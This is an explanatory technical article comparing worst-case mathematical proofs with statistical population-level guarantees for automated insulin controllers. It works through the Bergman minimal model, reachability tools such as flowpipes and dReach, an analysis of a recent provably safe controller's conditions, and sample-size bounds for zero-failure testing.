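# Worst-case proofs and population-level guarantees for controllers that treat variable patients

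## What does it mean to guarantee a controller that treats different patients?

An automated drug-delivery system measures a patient's condition, computes a dose, delivers it, and repeats the process a few minutes later. The best-known example is the artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas no longer makes any. Similar devices dose anaesthetics during surgery. Because patients respond differently to the same dose, engineers can either prove mathematically that a device is safe for every patient whose physiological characteristics lie within stated ranges, or show, with a stated statistical confidence, that it is safe for at least a stated share of a patient population. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI, who hope to certify AI systems in a comparable way, face the same choice with people and institutions in place of the patient's body.

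### The loop and its more urgent danger

The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, publishes a diagram of an artificial pancreas with four parts: a continuous glucose monitor, a control algorithm, an insulin pump and the patient. The algorithm, or controller, turns readings from the monitor, a sensor worn on the body, into insulin doses. The pump delivers them under the skin, glucose falls, and the next reading reflects the fall, which closes the loop. In *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems*, Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy (2024) contrast this with an open loop, in which the algorithm only tells the user how much to inject. They call for more rigorous verification of closed-loop systems because nobody checks the dose before it is delivered. They also point out that a system with no limit on its doses is prone to overdose.

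Too little insulin and too much are not equally dangerous. Too little leaves glucose high, and *An Intraoperative Glucose Control Benchmark for Formal Verification* (Chen, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2015) lists blindness and nerve damage among the possible outcomes. Too much causes low glucose, or hypoglycaemia, which can progress to coma and death. The American Diabetes Association's *Classification of Hypoglycemia* sets level 1 at readings below 70 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood) and level 2 at readings below 54. Level 3 is any severe episode in which the patient's mental or physical state has changed so much that they need help, whatever the glucose reading.

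A wearable pump also cannot remove insulin, so after an overdose the controller can only stop delivery and wait while the body clears the hormone. In an operating theatre, staff can infuse sugar as well. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026), a recent design for a provably safe insulin controller, therefore puts avoiding low glucose ahead of tight control at the upper end. Its safe range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, the same limits clinicians use for time in range, which is the share of time that glucose stays between them. The international target is at least 70% of readings in this range, with separate strict limits on time below 70 mg/dL.

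### A patient as three equations

A guarantee about patients whom nobody has treated yet needs a patient model, a set of equations that predict how the body responds to doses and disturbances. The one that recurs most in this field is the Bergman minimal model. In the form that Singh and colleagues use, it follows three quantities through time:

$$\dot G = -S_G\,G - X\,(G+G_b) + d$$

$$\dot X = -P_2\,X + P_3\,I$$

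$$\dot I = -n\,(I+I_b) + u/V$$

A dot means the rate of change per minute. $G$ is blood glucose minus the patient's basal (resting) level $G_b$, so actual glucose is $G+G_b$. $I$ is plasma insulin minus its basal level $I_b$. $X$ is remote insulin action, the effect of insulin that has left the blood and reached the tissues. The external inputs are $d$, the glucose that enters the blood from meals, and $u$, the rate at which the pump delivers insulin. The remaining symbols are parameters.

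| Parameter | In words | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| $S_G$ | Glucose effectiveness: how fast glucose returns to its basal level without extra insulin | 0.028 per minute |
| $P_2$ | How fast remote insulin action fades | 0.025 per minute |
| $P_3$ | How strongly plasma insulin builds up remote action | 0.000013 per minute² per mU/L |
| $n$ | How fast the body clears insulin from the plasma | 5/54 per minute |
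| $V$ | Volume in which the insulin spreads | 12 litres |
| $G_b$, $I_b$ | Basal glucose and basal insulin | differ by patient |

Read from the bottom up, the equations describe what happens to a dose of insulin. The pump raises plasma insulin, plasma insulin slowly builds remote action, and remote action removes glucose at a rate proportional to the glucose level. Most of the danger comes from the slow middle step. At the average values, plasma insulin has a half-life of about seven and a half minutes and remote action has one of about 28, so a dose keeps lowering glucose well after the pump has stopped. In *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, Bergman (2021) recalls that he and Claudio Cobelli tried a series of models, starting with the simplest, and could not account for the measured glucose curves without such a delay. Later experiments traced the delay to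 the slow passage of insulin from the blood into the fluid around the cells.

Bergman wanted a model simple enough for a doctor to estimate its parameters from one glucose test on one person. He mainly wanted to estimate insulin sensitivity, $S_I = P_3/P_2$, which measures how much remote action a given rise in plasma insulin eventually produces. The averages in the table give $5.2\times10^{-4}$ per minute per mU/L, close to the $5.1\times10^{-4}$ that *Lipid Composition of Cell Membranes and Its Relevance in Type 2 Diabetes* reports for healthy volunteers. Values for glucose effectiveness, $S_G$, agree less. The same article reports a human average of 0.021, while *An LMI-based Robust Fuzzy Controller for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2024), which uses the same three equations for type 1 diabetes, sets it to zero. This choice matters a good deal for safety because $S_G$ is the only term in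 the model that raises low glucose between meals while insulin stays at its basal level.

### Variation between patients and within one patient

A complete set of parameter values, written $\theta$, defines a virtual patient that engineers can simulate with the model. These values vary between patients and also within a patient, since a person's insulin sensitivity rises and falls over the day.

A proof that covers every constant $\theta$ in some range does not automatically cover a patient whose $\theta$ changes during treatment. Suppose a controller gives a large dose in the afternoon, while the patient is responding weakly to insulin, and the patient's sensitivity then rises in the evening with much of that dose still active. This cannot happen to a patient with constant parameters. To cover it in a worst-case proof, the analyst has to let $\theta$ vary within the range during treatment.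 In a statistical argument, the analyst has to sample whole courses of treatment, including the changes in $\theta$, rather than one set of parameters per patient.

One controller has to serve many patients whose parameters nobody knows exactly, because measuring each patient's parameters and adjusting the controller to fit is mostly impractical for the detailed models. Chen and colleagues note that standard hospital tests cannot measure most of the patient-dependent parameters, and that estimating them takes invasive and costly procedures. Even the 300 or so virtual patients in the simulator that the FDA accepts in place of some animal tests come with no formal guarantee that they cover everyone with type 1 diabetes.

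### The two guarantees

The worst-case guarantee starts from a parameter box $\Theta$, the set of all parameter combinations in which each parameter lies within its own stated interval. The analyst also states which disturbances are allowed (for instance, any meal pattern in which $d$ never exceeds a maximum) and from which states treatment may start. The claim is then:

$$\text{for all } \theta\in\Theta,\ \text{all allowed } d,\ \text{all allowed starting states and all } t\ge 0:\quad 70 \le G(t)+G_b \le 180.$$

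The formula means that glucose stays in the safe range at every moment, for every patient in the box, whatever they eat within the stated limit. It contains no probability, so one patient in the box who reaches 69 mg/dL even once refutes it, however rare that patient may be. Patients outside the box do not affect whether it holds. The controller is fixed before the patient is chosen, so the same controller must work for all patients, which is much harder to achieve than a suitable controller for each.

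For the population guarantee, the box gives way to a probability distribution $D$ over patients. Call a patient safely treated if glucose stays between 70 and 180 throughout a stated period of treatment. The analyst seldom knows $D$ and works from a random sample of patients. The claim has two layers:

$$\Pr_{\text{sample}}\Big[\ \Pr_{\theta\sim D}\big(\theta \text{ is safely treated}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\ \Big]\ \ge\ 1-\beta.$$

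The inner layer concerns the next patient. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, at most one patient in a hundred from this population will leave the safe range at any time during treatment. The outer layer concerns the analyst's sample, which may be misleading. The probability of drawing a misleading sample is at most $\beta$, and $1-\beta$ is the confidence level. *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) calls the misleading samples a "bad set", the extreme case being a draw that returns the same case every time. Industrial statisticians make claims of the same form, and ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* covers intervals that include at least a specified proportion of a population with a specified confidence level. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives this kind of guarantee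 for automated decision rules in general, in preference to a worst-case one, because worst-case assumptions over all parameter values can be overly conservative.

An example shows the difference between $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$. Suppose a tester tries a controller on 100 randomly chosen patients, sees no failures, and claims that it fails for at most 1% of the population. If it actually fails for 2%, the chance of 100 clean results is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. If it fails for just over 1%, the chance is about 37%. The claim therefore has $\varepsilon = 0.01$ but $\beta \approx 0.37$, so the evidence for it is poor. With 500 clean results, $\varepsilon$ is unchanged and $\beta$ drops below 0.01. The extra tests give the tester better reason to believe the 1% figure, but they don't make any patient safer. Adding the two numbers would be a mistake, as would reading $\beta$ as the share of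 patients who come to harm.

The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends on $D$. Campi and colleagues observe that the distribution sometimes describes how likely different situations are and sometimes only how much importance the designer gives them. A designer who spreads probability evenly over a parameter box and obtains $\varepsilon = 0.01$ has a guarantee for 99% of the box, which means 99% of patients only if real patients are also spread evenly over it.

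### Three invented patients

Take a deliberately crude controller. At bedtime it reads the patient's glucose and, if the value lies between 150 and 180 mg/dL, adds enough insulin to hold plasma insulin 10 mU/L above basal until morning. After that it ignores the sensor. (Real controllers do better; the open-source system OpenAPS, for one, withholds insulin when glucose falls below a threshold.) With no food overnight, and with insulin at its basal level to begin with, the three equations have a simple outcome. Glucose falls steadily towards the following level and never goes below it:

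$$\text{lowest glucose} = \frac{S_G\,G_b}{S_G + 10\,S_I}.$$

Ada, Ben and Cleo share a basal glucose of 110 mg/dL and a glucose effectiveness of 0.028, and differ only in insulin sensitivity. In a hypothetical population, each person is like one of these three.

| Patient | Insulin sensitivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Share of population | Lowest glucose overnight | In safe range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 90% | 93 mg/dL | yes |
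| Ben | 15 | 9.5% | 72 mg/dL | yes |
| Cleo | 20 | 0.5% | 64 mg/dL | no |

If the parameter box runs from 4 to 22 on the sensitivity scale, it includes Cleo, who leaves the safe range, so the worst-case guarantee fails. A population guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ still holds, because only one patient in 200 (0.005) leaves the safe range.

Suppose we narrow the box to sensitivities from 4 to 15 and tighten the population guarantee to $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The worst-case guarantee becomes true. The lowest glucose falls as sensitivity rises, so the worst-off patient in the box is Ben, at its upper end, and his lowest glucose is 72. The population guarantee becomes false, since one in 200 is more than one in 1,000. The controller and the patients haven't changed, so a verdict of "safe" means little without the box, or the distribution and $\varepsilon$, that go with it.

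Ben is also less safe than the table suggests. If his sensitivity rises by a third for one night, he has Cleo's parameters that night and his glucose falls to 64. The results for all three patients depend on glucose effectiveness, $S_G$. *An LMI-based Robust Fuzzy Controller for Blood Glucose Regulation* sets $S_G$ to zero, and with that value the formula gives a lowest glucose of zero for all three, including Ada.

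### A share of patients and a share of time

"99% of patients are always safe" and "every patient is safe 99% of the time" are different guarantees, and neither implies the other. Among 10,000 patients, the first allows up to 100 to leave the safe range, by any amount and for any length of time, while the other 9,900 never leave it. The second allows all 10,000 to leave it, each for 1% of the time, which is about 14 minutes a day or, if the lapses fall together, more than three and a half days in a row once a year. The population guarantee is of the first kind, but clinical results are usually reported as time in range, which is a measure of the second kind.

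Averages hide the difference. Cleo's glucose starts at 170 mg/dL at bedtime, falls below 70 after about two hours, and stays there for the remaining six hours of an eight-hour night, which is a quarter of her day. If everyone's glucose is otherwise always in range, the population's average time in range is still just under 99.9%. Cleo's own time in range is 75%, which meets the 70% target, so only the separate limit on time below 70 mg/dL would reveal the problem.

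## How can safety be proved for every patient in a parameter range?

A parameter box contains infinitely many patients, so simulating them one at a time can never show that all of them are safe. Engineers can instead calculate with whole sets of patients at once and follow each set through time. They can also show, without following glucose through time, that it turns back whenever it reaches the edge of the safe range, even with the worst parameter values in the box. Researchers have tried both methods on insulin controllers.

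### Following all patients at once

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the allowed starting states, parameters and disturbances. The worst-case guarantee holds if glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every state in this set. Iraky and Sogokon (2026) note in *TERA* that the set can be calculated exactly only for some special classes of linear systems. The Bergman model is nonlinear because it multiplies remote insulin action by glucose. Analysts therefore compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If every state in the larger set is safe, the guarantee holds for every patient in the parameter range. The result is inconclusive if the larger set includes unsafe states, because they may be states that no patient can enter.

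The calculation treats each parameter as an extra state variable that can start anywhere in its range and whose rate of change is zero. This covers patients who differ from each other, but not a patient whose insulin sensitivity rises in the evening.

The basic tool is interval arithmetic, which R. E. Moore developed in the 1960s. It replaces each number with an interval and computes an interval that must contain the result. For example, the lowest overnight glucose under the crude bedtime controller is $S_G G_b/(S_G+10\,S_I)$. Suppose basal glucose $G_b$ is 110 mg/dL, insulin sensitivity $S_I$ ranges from 4 to 15 (× 10⁻⁴), and glucose effectiveness $S_G$ ranges from 0.028 to 0.030. The numerator then lies between 3.08 and 3.30, and the denominator between 0.032 and 0.045. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives 68 mg/dL, so the calculation cannot rule out low glucose.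 But the worst-off patient in this range is Ben, whose glucose never falls below 72. The calculation gives a lower figure because it uses a glucose effectiveness of 0.028 in the numerator and 0.030 in the denominator, and no patient can have both values at once. *Offline and Online Use of Interval and Set-Based Approaches for Control* (2023) calls this the dependency effect.

The usual remedy is to split the box. If the range of glucose effectiveness is cut into four equal pieces, the same calculation gives lower bounds between 70.8 and 72.1 mg/dL, and the proof succeeds. The union of the pieces is still a valid enclosure, as *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explains, and it can be far tighter. Four pieces are manageable for one parameter, but splitting each of 18 parameters this way produces almost 69 billion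 boxes.

A second kind of over-estimation builds up over time. A controller gives more insulin to patients with higher glucose, so strong insulin action tends to go with high glucose. An enclosure that stores only the lowest and highest value of each variable loses this link. It then includes impossible combinations of low glucose and strong insulin action, which would lead to hypoglycaemia, and the next time step starts from these too. This is called the wrapping effect. Taylor models reduce it by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting values and time, which preserves the links between variables, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remaining error. A chain of such enclosures, one per time step, is called a flowpipe.

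*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) computes flowpipes for a night of insulin treatment. The controller switches between five fixed insulin rates according to the sensor reading, and the patient model has ten variables. At the start, the patient's glucose is between 120 and 160 mg/dL, and the patient eats a meal containing 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate. The controller then acts every five minutes for 12 hours, while the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in any pattern. The researchers ran the analysis for two sets of insulin rates, with and without sensor error, and each run took 223 to 316 seconds.

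With the lower set of insulin rates, the flowpipe stayed above 70 mg/dL all night, which proves that the model patient never becomes hypoglycaemic. The flowpipe also rose above 300 mg/dL, although none of the simulations did. Either some untried combination of meal, starting glucose and sensor error leads there, or the enclosure is too loose. With the higher set of rates, the flowpipe stayed between 70 and 300 mg/dL, which rules out both hypoglycaemia and glucose above 300. The researchers also wanted glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two hours, around waking, but could not prove this for either set.

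The proof covers one virtual patient, whose physiological parameters are fixed at published values while the meal, starting glucose and sensor error vary. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan also replaced the original digestion equations with a fitted curve that may be off by about 0.03 units per gram of carbohydrate, compared with a peak of about 0.10. They argue that the original equations only approximate laboratory data anyway. That is reasonable, but the proof holds only for the fitted curve.

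### What "unsafe" means to dReach

Another approach searches for a counterexample instead of enclosing every possible outcome. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) presents dReach, a tool that does this for hybrid systems, in which quantities change continuously but the rules sometimes switch. A glucose control loop is hybrid if the controller picks a new insulin rate at each reading. dReach turns the safety question into a logical formula that is true if some patient in the parameter box, starting from an allowed state, has glucose outside the safe range at some time within the limit.

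No algorithm can always correctly decide whether a controller is safe for every patient in a range, even for quite simple hybrid systems. Gao and colleagues avoid this limit by relaxing the question slightly. The user picks a small positive number δ, and the tool returns one of two answers. "Safe" means that no counterexample exists under the original conditions. "δ-unsafe" means that a counterexample exists when every condition in the formula is loosened by δ.

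Suppose δ is 0.001 and the lowest glucose any patient can reach is 70.0005 mg/dL. Every patient is safe, but the loosened limit is 70.001, so the tool may correctly return "δ-unsafe". The loosening applies to the patient's equations as well as to the glucose limit, so small allowances can add up over a long treatment. Errors of this kind can only produce false alarms, which are safer in a medical device than missed dangers. Gao and colleagues argue that a δ-unsafe system should count as unsafe anyway, because the physical world always disturbs it a little. This is hard to dispute for glucose control, since a sensor error of 10 mg/dL is 10,000 times the δ in the example.

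A "safe" answer from dReach holds only up to a maximum time and a maximum number of switches, called the depth. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. dReach also relies on interval enclosures internally, so it shares their weakness. In a three-variable example from Gao and colleagues, the enclosures blow up and dReach does not finish in reasonable time, although the flowpipe tool Flow\* handles it well. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) has since removed the limits on time and switches, in theory, for robust properties, meaning those that still hold under small perturbations. It shows that every true property of this kind has a proof in a suitable logic, but this does not establish how long it would take to find such a proof for a patient model.

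### The surgery benchmark

In 2015, Chen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania applied dReach to a realistic medical problem, controlling glucose in a person with diabetes during heart surgery. The patient model comes from the FDA-accepted simulator. Only seven of the model's 13 states are needed, along with 18 parameters, because insulin and sugar enter through a vein rather than the skin or gut. A clinician measures glucose about every 30 minutes, and the controller sets the insulin rate from the current value and the change since the last one. The controller also gives sugar when glucose is at or below 60 mg/dL, or below 100 mg/dL and falling fast. The safe range is 60 to 180 mg/dL.

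| What varies | Greatest depth proved safe | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| All starting states and parameters, over their full ranges | 3 | 30 hours |
| Starting states over their full ranges, parameters fixed | 7 | 16.4 hours |
| States and parameters within ±0.5 of one nominal patient | 7 | 8.1 hours |

In each row, dReach failed to finish the next depth. Chen and colleagues equate depth 3 with at most one hour of surgery and depth 7 with at most three and a half hours. Every glucose measurement uses one step of depth. So does every moment when the patient's liver stops releasing glucose or the kidneys start to excrete it, because the model treats these changes as switches.

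Only the first row covers a wide range of patients, but an hour is much shorter than a typical heart operation. The second row covers a single patient with known parameters and an unknown starting state. The third is hard to interpret. If the ±0.5 applies to every quantity in its own units, body weight can vary by half a kilogram, while the liver's glucose effectiveness, nominally 0.004 per minute, can vary by more than a hundred times its value.

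Even the theorem in the first row covers only the patients in the box who pass a screening. Before an operation, staff monitor a patient's glucose and may postpone surgery if it is unstable. The benchmark imitates this with a monitoring phase. If glucose leaves a control range during that phase (70 to 130 mg/dL in the paper's example), the run ends in a state labelled "not admit", which does not count as unsafe. The full ranges allow plasma glucose to start almost anywhere between 0 and 1,000 mg/dL, so the screening removes a very large part of the box. A hospital that skipped the screening could not rely on the theorem.

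The range for body weight, 0 to 300 kg, is stranger still. The equations divide each dose by body weight, so they have no meaning at zero, and just above zero an ordinary dose becomes enormous per kilogram. It is hard to see how such a patient could be safe. One possible explanation for the proof's success is that dReach looks for counterexamples only within the range stated for each variable, and for plasma insulin that range ends at 30 pmol/kg. When glucose is steady at 100 mg/dL, the controller's formula gives an infusion rate of 1. With the nominal parameters, this rate would eventually bring plasma insulin to about 4 pmol/kg in a patient of 90 kg, and to over 30 in anyone lighter than about 12 kg. (This calculation is not in the paper.) dReach may therefore have excluded runs with very light patients without counting them as unsafe. This does not matter for an adult surgical ward, but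 it shows that a proof can cover much less than the stated parameter range.

### Checking only the edges

The other method of proof checks whether glucose is rising or falling at the limits of the safe range, instead of following patients through time. Glucose changes continuously, so a patient can't get from 71 to 69 mg/dL without passing through 70, and glucose can't be rising at that moment. If glucose is always rising at 70, nobody who starts above 70 can go below it. Likewise, if glucose is always falling at 180, nobody who starts below 180 can exceed it.

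In the Bergman model, the rate of change at 70 mg/dL is

$$S_G\,(G_b-70)\;-\;70\,X\;+\;d .$$

The first term is the body's own pull back towards its basal level and the second is the effect of insulin. The worst case has the smallest glucose effectiveness, the strongest insulin action and no meal. Glucose still rises if

$$X \;<\; \frac{S_G\,(G_b-70)}{70}.$$

For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the right-hand side is 0.028 × 40/70 = 0.016 per minute. Under the bedtime controller, remote insulin action rises towards 0.005 in Ada, 0.015 in Ben and 0.020 in Cleo, so Ada and Ben are safe and Cleo isn't. The check agrees with the earlier results and doesn't require calculating how glucose changes overnight.

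This method can fail when the right-hand side of the inequality is not positive, which happens if basal glucose is 70 or less or if glucose effectiveness is zero. Any insulin action above basal then pushes glucose out of range, whatever the controller does at that point. The controller must have kept insulin action low beforehand. Remote insulin action follows plasma insulin with a delay, and plasma insulin follows the pump, so a complete proof has to bound all three.

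In return, the proof has no time limit. It also holds if parameters change during treatment, as long as they stay in the box, because it assumes the worst values at every moment. It would cover Ben's sensitive night if the box included that night's values. Flowpipes and dReach don't cover such changes because they fix the parameters at the start.

### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh and colleagues base their controller on a proof of this type. They assume that $S_G$, $P_2$, $P_3$ and $n$ each lie between known positive limits and that the glucose input from meals never exceeds a maximum $\overline D$. The pump can deliver at any rate from zero to a maximum $\overline u$. The controller receives the patient's basal glucose, but no other parameter values and no meal announcements.

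Only glucose can be measured, so an extended Kalman filter estimates remote insulin action and plasma insulin. The filter runs the patient model alongside the real patient and corrects it with each sensor reading. $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_I$ are the largest errors in these estimates. Singh and colleagues call their controller model-free because its formulas contain no patient parameters, but the filter uses the patient model with average parameter values.

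The controller calculates the dose in three successive steps. Each step uses a function $\Psi$, which is 0 for inputs up to 0, rises smoothly for inputs between 0 and 1, and is 1 for inputs of 1 or more.

1. The controller sets a target for remote insulin action. The target is zero as long as glucose is at or below 125 mg/dL, the middle of the safe range, and rises to a maximum $\kappa_1$ at 180.
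2. It compares the target with the estimated remote action. The further the estimate lies below the target, the higher it sets a second target, for plasma insulin, up to a maximum $\kappa_2$.
3. It compares this second target with the estimated plasma insulin. The further the estimate lies below it, the faster the pump runs, up to $\overline u$.

If an estimate is above its target, the corresponding output is zero, since the pump cannot remove insulin. The gap between target and estimate has to stay within a tolerance that shrinks over time. For remote action, the tolerance starts at $p_X$ and shrinks towards $q_X$ at a speed set by $\mu_X$. The tolerance for plasma insulin is defined the same way, with $p_I$, $q_I$ and $\mu_I$.

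The theorem requires six conditions. An underline marks the smallest value of a parameter in the box, and an overline marks the largest. $R_X$ is the speed that remote action must be able to reach to stay within tolerance of its target. It equals the target's maximum rate of change, plus $\mu_X(p_X-q_X)$ for the shrinking tolerance, plus an allowance for changes in the estimation error. $R_I$ is the corresponding speed for plasma insulin.

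| Name | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FC1a | $180\,(\kappa_1-p_X-\Delta_X)>\overline D$ | At 180 mg/dL, insulin removes glucose faster than the largest meal adds it |
| FC1b | $\underline S_G\,(G_b-70)>70\,(p_X+\Delta_X)$ | At 70 mg/dL, the body's own recovery outweighs leftover insulin |
| FC2a | $\underline P_3(\kappa_2-\Delta_I-p_I)>R_X+\overline P_2(\kappa_1+\Delta_X-q_X)$ | Plasma insulin can raise remote action fast enough |
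| FC2b | $\underline P_2(q_X-\Delta_X)-\overline P_3(p_I+\Delta_I)>R_X$ | Remote action fades fast enough when its target drops |
| FC3a | $\overline u/V-\overline n(\kappa_2-q_I+\Delta_I+I_b)>R_I$ | The pump can raise plasma insulin fast enough |
| FC3b | $\underline n(q_I-\Delta_I+I_b)>R_I$ | The body clears plasma insulin fast enough when the pump is off |

If all six hold, glucose starts inside the safe range, and both estimates start within tolerance of their targets, glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL forever and the pump never exceeds its limits.

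The proof starts with plasma insulin, the variable closest to the pump. Suppose that the gap for plasma insulin reaches its tolerance for the first time at some moment. If plasma insulin is too low, the pump is running at full speed, and FC3a guarantees that plasma insulin is rising fast enough to close the gap. This is a contradiction, because a gap that was closing could not have just reached its tolerance. FC3b gives the same contradiction when plasma insulin is too high. Once the gap for plasma insulin is known to stay within its tolerance, the argument is repeated for remote action with FC2a and FC2b, and then for glucose with FC1a and FC1b.

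### Can the six conditions hold together?

Such a theorem is useful only if its conditions can be met. Singh and colleagues give no values for the gains $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, the tolerances, the estimation errors or the meal limit. They describe the conditions as verified after a simulation in which glucose stayed in range, but a simulation cannot verify inequalities about worst cases. The following arithmetic, which is not from their paper, uses their simulated patient with a basal glucose of 80 mg/dL and lets each parameter vary by up to 30% above or below its average, as in their robustness tests.

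FC1b is the easiest to check. The smallest glucose effectiveness is 0.0196 per minute, and the basal level is only 10 mg/dL above the lower limit, so

$$p_X+\Delta_X \;<\; \frac{0.0196\times 10}{70} \;=\; 0.0028 \text{ per minute}.$$

Remote insulin action may exceed its target by at most this amount, which includes both the controller's tolerance and the error in the estimate. At average insulin sensitivity, a rise of about 5 mU/L in plasma insulin eventually produces an excess this large. The bedtime controller used 10.

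If a meal adds at most 1 mg/dL of glucose per minute, FC1a requires $\kappa_1$ to be greater than 1/180, or about 0.0056 per minute.

FC2b limits how fast the target for remote action may change. Its left-hand side is smaller than $\underline P_2\,q_X$, and $q_X$ is smaller than $p_X$, so the target must always change more slowly than 0.0175 × 0.0028 = 0.000049 per minute².

The theorem allows a patient to start just below 180 mg/dL and eat nothing. The target begins close to $\kappa_1$ and drops to zero by the time glucose reaches 125. If all the conditions hold, remote action can never be more than 0.0028 below its target, so it never falls below −0.0028. Even at that limit, the patient with the lowest glucose effectiveness in the box gets from 180 to 125 within 60 minutes. The target therefore drops by at least 0.0056 in that time, an average of at least 0.000093 per minute². This is nearly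 twice what FC2b permits, so the three conditions cannot all hold.

A smaller meal doesn't help. A patient with average glucose effectiveness makes the same descent in at most 37 minutes, so FC2b requires $\kappa_1$ to be below about two-thirds of $q_X$. But FC1a requires $\kappa_1$ to be greater than $p_X$, which is greater than $q_X$ however small the meal. For this box and this basal glucose, no choice of gains, tolerances or shape of $\Psi$ makes the theorem apply to every starting point it allows.

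One way to avoid this problem is to restrict the starting points. A patient who starts at the basal level and never absorbs more than 1 mg/dL per minute only reaches about 131 mg/dL, as long as insulin doesn't fall below basal. The target then hardly moves, and FC2b might hold. Real meals are larger, however. The meal curve that Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan fitted peaks at about 2.9 mg/dL per minute for 50 grams of carbohydrate. A higher basal glucose also makes the conditions easier to satisfy. At Ada's 110 mg/dL, the limit from FC1b is 0.0112, and the argument above no longer rules the conditions out.

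FC1a is also stricter than it needs to be. It leaves out the body's own glucose removal, which at 180 mg/dL is at least 1.96 mg/dL per minute for the simulated patient. With meals of up to 1 mg/dL per minute, glucose would fall from 180 mg/dL without any extra insulin. Keeping glucose removal in the proof would make the theorem work for small meals, but not for meals of 3 mg/dL per minute, because $\kappa_1$ would again have to be greater than about 0.0058.

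The six conditions are sufficient for safety, but a controller that violates them may still keep every patient in range. In that case, only the simulations support the claim of safety, and the proof contributes nothing until someone finds design values that satisfy the conditions.

### How hard are the estimation bounds?

The theorem assumes that the estimation errors never exceed the limits $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_I$. Singh and colleagues ask for "hard guarantees rather than probabilistic assumptions", but they set each limit to three standard deviations of the error, as calculated by the Kalman filter, so this assumption is only very probably true at any given moment. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them lie outside three standard deviations. With a reading every five minutes, that is about 0.8 violations per day for each estimate. The violations would probably cluster,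 since successive errors are similar. A single violation doesn't necessarily push glucose out of range, but the proof no longer covers what happens next.

The filter's standard deviation may also be too small. The filter calculates it from average parameters and an assumed level of noise, so it doesn't grow when a patient differs from the average unless the designer assumes more noise. If a patient's $P_3$ is 30% above average, remote action eventually becomes 30% stronger than the filter's model predicts for the same plasma insulin. When the predicted value is 0.0056, the error is about 0.0017 before glucose readings correct it, which is already 60% of the 0.0028 that FC1b allows.

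None of the six conditions includes error in the glucose reading, because the proof assumes that the controller receives the true glucose value. This omission hardly matters near 70 mg/dL. The target for insulin action is zero below 125 mg/dL, so the sensor would have to read 55 mg/dL too high to cause an unwanted dose. The omission matters more near 180 mg/dL, where a reading that is too low makes the controller aim for less insulin than FC1a relies on.

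### What the simulations showed

The first tests used the same three-state model as the proof. Singh and colleagues compared their controller with four others over three days with ten unannounced meals. Theirs kept an average patient in range 100% of the time, with a peak of 170 mg/dL, and did the same for a patient with three times the insulin sensitivity. A sliding mode controller left the sensitive patient below 70 mg/dL for 35% of the time. A linear predictive controller with no safety theorem also kept both patients in range 100% of the time, though it needed several hundred times as much computing time. These results support the new controller's design, especially for a small wearable device, but they also show that a controller without a safety proof can keep both patients in range throughout the test.

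They then ran 300 more simulations of three days each. In 100 of them the patient's parameters varied by up to 30% for $S_G$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ and up to 10% for the basal values. In another 100 the size and timing of meals varied, and in the last 100 both the parameters and the meals varied. Time in range was 100% in every run.

The last test ran the same controller, without any adjustment, on a simulator with 13 states. Unlike the three equations, this simulator includes the slow passage of insulin from under the skin into the blood. The test used six virtual patients, first without food and then with three meals a day of 40, 60 and 40 grams of carbohydrate.

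| | No meals | Three meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in range | 99.65% | 93.40% |
| Lowest time in range of any patient | 98.96% | 89.58% |
| Patients who went above 180 mg/dL | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Patients who went below 70 mg/dL | none | none |

This is a very good result by clinical standards, well above the 70% target. But it fails as a test of the theorem's claim, because with meals every patient left the range that the controller is supposed to enforce. The paper acknowledges that its proof applies only to the three-state model and that the mismatch was a deliberate stress test. It lists an extension to the larger model as an open problem. In these six patients, glucose left the range only on the high side, which is less dangerous than the low side, and never reached 250 mg/dL.

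## How can safety be guaranteed for a stated share of patients?

None of the six virtual patients in Singh and colleagues' last test had glucose below 70 mg/dL, but six patients are weak evidence about a population. Even if they were a random sample, the result would only rule out failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. Population guarantees come from this kind of calculation, which requires a random sample of patients and a way to find out whether each one stayed safe, but no equations for the patient's body.

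### What a run of safe patients proves

Suppose a controller fails for a share $p$ of the population, and a tester tries it on $N$ patients picked independently and at random. Each patient is safe with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ are safe with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is greater than $1-\beta^{1/N}$, this probability is less than $\beta$. After a test without failures, the tester can therefore claim, with confidence $1-\beta$, that

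$$p \;\le\; 1-\beta^{1/N}.$$

The zero-failure bound for 300 patients at 95% confidence is 0.99%. At that confidence level, the bound for $N$ patients is close to $3/N$.

| Failure rate to be claimed | Safe patients needed at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | about 13.8 million |

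Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional patients than lowering the failure rate. Reducing $\beta$ from 5% to one in a million takes 4.6 times as many patients, while reducing the failure rate by the same factor of 50,000 takes 50,000 times as many.

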